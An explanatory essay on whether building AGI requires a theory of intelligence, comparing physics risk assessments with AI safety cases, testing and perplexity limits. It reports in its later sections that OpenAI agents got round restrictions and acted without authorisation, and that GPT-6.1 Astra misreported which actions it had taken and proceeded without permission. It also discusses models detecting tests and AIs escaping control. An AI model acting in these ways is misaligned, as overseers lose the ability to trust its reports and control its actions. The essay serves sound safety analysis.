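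Leaks are a concern for FrontierMath too, because OpenAI commissioned it and had access to many of the problems. Leaks would not easily explain a correct proof of something nobody had proved before. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to work out how many of the manuscripts are correct, new and interesting.

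### Whole research projects

AI systems have done less well at research, which often lacks the clear question that usually comes with a mathematical problem. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

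Two projects are too few to show why agents fail, and newer models might do better. But OpenAI makes only limited claims for its own models. It announced an "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026) that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

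This is roughly what Roitblat would expect, since people still choose the problems and decide what counts as a solution. That division of labour may not be permanent. Anthropic (2026) estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these estimates, so they need independent checks.

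### What researchers expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey as part of its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76 per cent of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, and just over half were from North America.

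Respondents to this survey weren't asked whether AGI needs a theory, though people often cite their answers as evidence that it does. Someone could think scaling is insufficient and still expect people to find the missing methods by trial and error. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not represent the whole field, and they answered before the systems of 2026 existed. It's unclear whether they would count the newer training methods behind those systems as a current approach or a new one.

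The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047. The survey's demanding definition required AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

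In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, gave a much earlier date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Different definitions and participants may explain much of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An expert's doubts are therefore weak evidence that a method has reached its limit.

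### What the record can and cannot test

The record so far mostly favours Turing and Sutton. People have trained systems whose workings they largely don't understand, and the systems have kept improving at tasks nobody programmed them to do. This record is also better evidence for builders than evolution is, because it comes from engineers using their own methods, and we can see their failures as well as their successes.

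Van Rooij and colleagues drew the practical conclusion that the performance of such systems can't scale up, but it has since scaled up a great deal. They could still be right that today's systems don't behave like people. Centaur's trouble adapting when it played by itself fits that claim. But a machine could do the full range of human intellectual work, which is what most companies want, without making the same mistakes or choices as people.

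If even a few of OpenAI's proofs turn out to be correct, original and based on a new way of looking at a problem, Roitblat was wrong about insight, at least in mathematics. He would still be right that a high score, on any test, doesn't establish how a system solved the problems, although better-designed tests can make other explanations less plausible.

Hales's argument depends on what he means by thinking. If he means solving problems, the comparison with a flight simulator fails, because a simulator doesn't take its passengers anywhere, while a program that solves a real problem has really solved it. If he means consciousness, no benchmark measures that. Benchmarks also can't show how strong the selection effect is, because learning how often intelligence evolves would take evidence from biology or from other planets.

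Landgrebe and Smith say machines will never manage open-ended environments, so one clear success would refute them. Games and mathematics problems aren't open-ended enough to count. A better test would be for a system to run an ordinary business or laboratory for several years, without people rescuing it when circumstances changed.

Deutsch could also turn out to be wrong. He is interested in new explanations, such as a new theory in physics, whereas a proof usually answers a question that someone has already asked. The rejected research projects fit his view, though plenty of creative people have had their results rejected. He would be wrong if people built a machine without first understanding creativity, and it produced an important new explanation that survived experiments.

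## Prediction and safety without a theory

Even if people can build AGI without a theory, they may be unable to tell beforehand whether it will be safe. Physicists have faced a similar problem with experiments that might conceivably have destroyed the world, and they studied the risk before running them.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might fuse more nitrogen, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon worked out that this was extremely unlikely, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a Los Alamos report in 1946.

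They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so they assumed a rate close to the highest they thought possible. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, which meant the reaction would die out. They could show this without a theory of the force that holds nuclei together, because they needed only an upper limit on the energy produced. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

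The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had told her he would have stopped it if the chance of such a disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later insisted that there had never been any chance.

### The collider and the cosmic rays

The argument that the Large Hadron Collider is safe relies mainly on observation. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth all the time, and some of the collisions release more energy than the LHC's do. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ rays energetic enough to do this hit each square centimetre per second. Over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, that is 250,000 a second, or more than 3 × 10²² since the planet formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each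 of its two main detectors. The Earth had therefore already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.

This argument works even if nobody knows what the collisions might produce, but it has a gap. A cosmic ray hits something nearly stationary, so any new particle would fly off at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams collide head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough to stay.

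The worry was mainly about microscopic black holes, which the LHC could make if space has extra dimensions of a certain kind. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but no experiment has detected that radiation directly. Ellis and colleagues therefore also considered black holes that don't evaporate. Electrically charged ones would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, where billions would have collected by now. Neutral ones might escape the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. If they grew fast enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed those stars too, but astronomers still observe them.

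### What if the safety argument is wrong?

When experts calculate that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion, they give the risk only on the assumption that their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the possibility that it isn't:

total risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose experts put the risk at one in a billion, but their argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

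One in a thousand isn't an especially pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can have a serious flaw without being retracted.

They found a flaw of this kind in the history of RHIC, an earlier collider on Long Island. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how people worried in 1999 that RHIC might make black holes or strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists used cosmic rays to calculate that the risk from strangelets was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk the physicists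 calculated.

The physicists had also missed a selection effect, since people can ask about such disasters only on planets that have escaped them. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They reasoned that if such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, whereas the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year. The conclusion still held, but the people who approved the collider had relied on a faulty argument.

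Calculations can also fail because they leave something out. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release as much energy as 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released as much as 15 million tonnes would, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers had an adequate theory of nuclear reactions but applied it to an oversimplified model of the bomb.

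Ord and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word. That seems a little harsh, because a flaw in an argument for safety isn't itself evidence of danger, and nobody had a well-supported theory in which the LHC destroyed the Earth. They are right, though, that extremely small estimates deserve little weight, because nobody's arguments are reliable enough to support them. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the LHC review, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk.

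A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. In the example, the chance that two independent arguments are both flawed would be one in a million. If the risk in that case were still one in a thousand, the total risk would be about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues praised the work on black holes for combining several arguments. However, real arguments often share assumptions, so they can fail together.

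### No cosmic rays for AI

AI companies don't have an argument like the one from cosmic rays. Human-level general intelligence has evolved only once, as far as we know, and our arrival harmed many other species. Nobody can set an upper limit on the harm an AI could do, as Konopinski's group did for the heat from nitrogen, because we don't know what quantity to calculate.

The companies can't get exact probabilities from experience either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares their position to that of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Those engineers had no large trials to draw on and had to rely on rough expert judgement. The paper adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so taking them seriously doesn't commit us to worrying about every far-fetched danger.

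The companies can attempt a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could start by arguing that a system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, using tests that show it fails at the necessary tasks. But this argument gets weaker as systems improve, and eventually developers have to argue that a system won't do great harm even though it could.

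The formula applies to this kind of argument too. Suppose the estimated chance of serious harm in a safety case is one in 10,000, but there is a one in ten chance that the tests miss something important, and the risk is one in 20 if they do. The total risk is then about one in 200, roughly 50 times the original estimate. These numbers are invented, and a theory would be useful partly because it would give people better grounds for choosing such numbers.

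### Theory first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people don't understand AI well enough to build a superhuman version safely. They say that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a network's billions of numbers, but not how the finished numbers produce its behaviour, so they can't check what goals the network has. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training a system to behave well doesn't guarantee that it will share its trainers' goals. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had more children but still produced people who invented contraception.

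Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers usually learn from failures, but they expect this to stop working once an AI is powerful enough to escape human control, because people would have no second attempt. They therefore want a worldwide halt. Their argument is stronger if minds start to work differently beyond some threshold of ability, and weaker if abilities grow gradually, because engineers could then learn more from each system about the next.

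Kelly reaches a milder conclusion. He calls current alignment work "unscientific trial and error" and thinks we may have to know how a mind represents its thoughts before we can give it values and not just rules.

However, a theory of intelligence might not include a theory of values. AIXI's definition, for example, doesn't include a way to make its reward match what people want. An agent like AIXI might maximize its reward by seizing control of the source. A theory that covered only how to make machines more capable could make them less safe by helping people build powerful systems sooner.

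### Testing and repair

Most AI companies instead test their systems and add safeguards as they go. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies in which companies promise to keep risks acceptable. Developers typically plan to test a model during training, before release, and after release, and to update their policies as they learn more.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes such a system. While a model is in training, OpenAI keeps it in a closed computer environment without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. It requires a safety review before its own staff can use the model for practical work, and another before the public can. OpenAI admits that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it uses several kinds of protection at once.

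This is the same idea as using several safety arguments. If three safeguards each failed independently once in 100 times, all three would fail together once in a million times. But if there were also a one in 1,000 chance that some trick would defeat all three at once, the total risk would be about one in 1,000. A capable AI might look for such a trick, which makes its safeguards harder to assess than a boiler's.

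Several times in 2026, OpenAI's agents got round restrictions or did things nobody had authorised, and the company strengthened its safeguards afterwards. Supporters of testing can fairly say that this is how engineers make things safer. As with steam engines, though, the method works only if the failures are survivable and visible.

### What a partial theory could do

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of how networks learn, but they don't say that companies should wait for it. They think some regulation of AI will probably be necessary, and point out that a technology we can't clearly describe is hard to regulate. A theory could help by identifying which quantities matter. They also hope it will give a firmer basis to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what particular parts of a trained network do. Such work could address the complaint that nobody can check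 what a system is trying to achieve, even if it doesn't explain intelligence in general.

One weakness of their programme as a basis for safety, however, is that by their own account it emphasises accurate predictions about average behaviour over strict limits on the worst case. A system that behaves well in 999,999 cases out of a million has an excellent average, but it will still behave badly a thousand times in a billion requests. Engineers would also need to know what those failures have in common, since a thousand rude replies are a much smaller problem than a thousand attempts to disable a safeguard.

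### What OpenAI foresaw in 2026

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models before continuing it. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions.) OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. OpenAI thus comes close to admitting that nobody has a theory good enough to predict the next level from the last.

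The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not what happens when people use the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that following them in full would be far better than current practice, but he doesn't think it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

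OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive about which actions it had and hadn't taken. Jain said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

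The decision is good evidence that testing is useful, because OpenAI found the problems before the public had the model and gave up a planned release. However, it is little evidence that the company can predict such problems, since OpenAI had intended to improve on GPT-6 Astra and learned that the new model was less honest only by testing it. The tests also cannot establish that OpenAI found every problem, particularly if a model can detect when it is being tested.

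The delay was short. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

### A limit based on loss

Developers can predict a larger model's loss much better than its abilities. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave new evidence of this. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. On OpenAI's main collection of test text, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It has since fallen below 0.8, and OpenAI's models have made large advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels of loss.

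He expects more new abilities to appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he said OpenAI doesn't know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them. He also expects current alignment checks to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

Pachocki therefore proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go beyond it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One example he gave was a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted developers to show that they had adequate safeguards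 before passing each limit.

A limit on perplexity doesn't require a theory. Engineers could set safe pressures for boilers by testing them, without knowing Carnot's work. But pressure bursts boilers, and nobody has shown that low perplexity makes an AI dangerous. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and that scores also depend on the text and how a developer divides it into tokens. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity would have missed it.

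The proposal also didn't specify the safety milestone that would allow developers to continue, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Some companies have slowed down without waiting for these details. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

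### Intelligence in general or these systems?

The LHC's safety review didn't require a complete theory of physics, and engineers can make aircraft safe without fully understanding turbulence. Some AI safeguards also don't depend on knowing what intelligence is. For example, cutting a computer off from the internet limits what any program on it can do, however intelligent the program is. Nguyen distinguishes understanding a system scientifically from making sure that it performs reliably, and engineers have often built reliable systems that they only partly understood.

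For trained systems, though, reliability depends on how they will act in situations nobody has tested. Developers would need to know what a network has learned to pursue, whether its stated reasons are its real ones, and how further training will change both. Because these questions are about particular systems, a theory that answered them for large language models wouldn't have to cover brains or provide a measure of intelligence.

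A theory of current AI systems might fail on a new kind of machine. A more general theory would matter most at that point, especially if AI systems started designing successors that worked in unfamiliar ways. Until then, a theory of current systems would probably do more for safety than a theory of intelligence too abstract to apply to any of them.

Ord and colleagues suggest testing whether people understand a risk by checking whether their theory correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. Before each training run, an AI company could publish a forecast of how often the model would misreport its actions or exceed its instructions. Independent evaluators could then count how often it did, and compare the forecast with a simple guess that the new model would behave like the last one. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a useful case because that guess would have been wrong.
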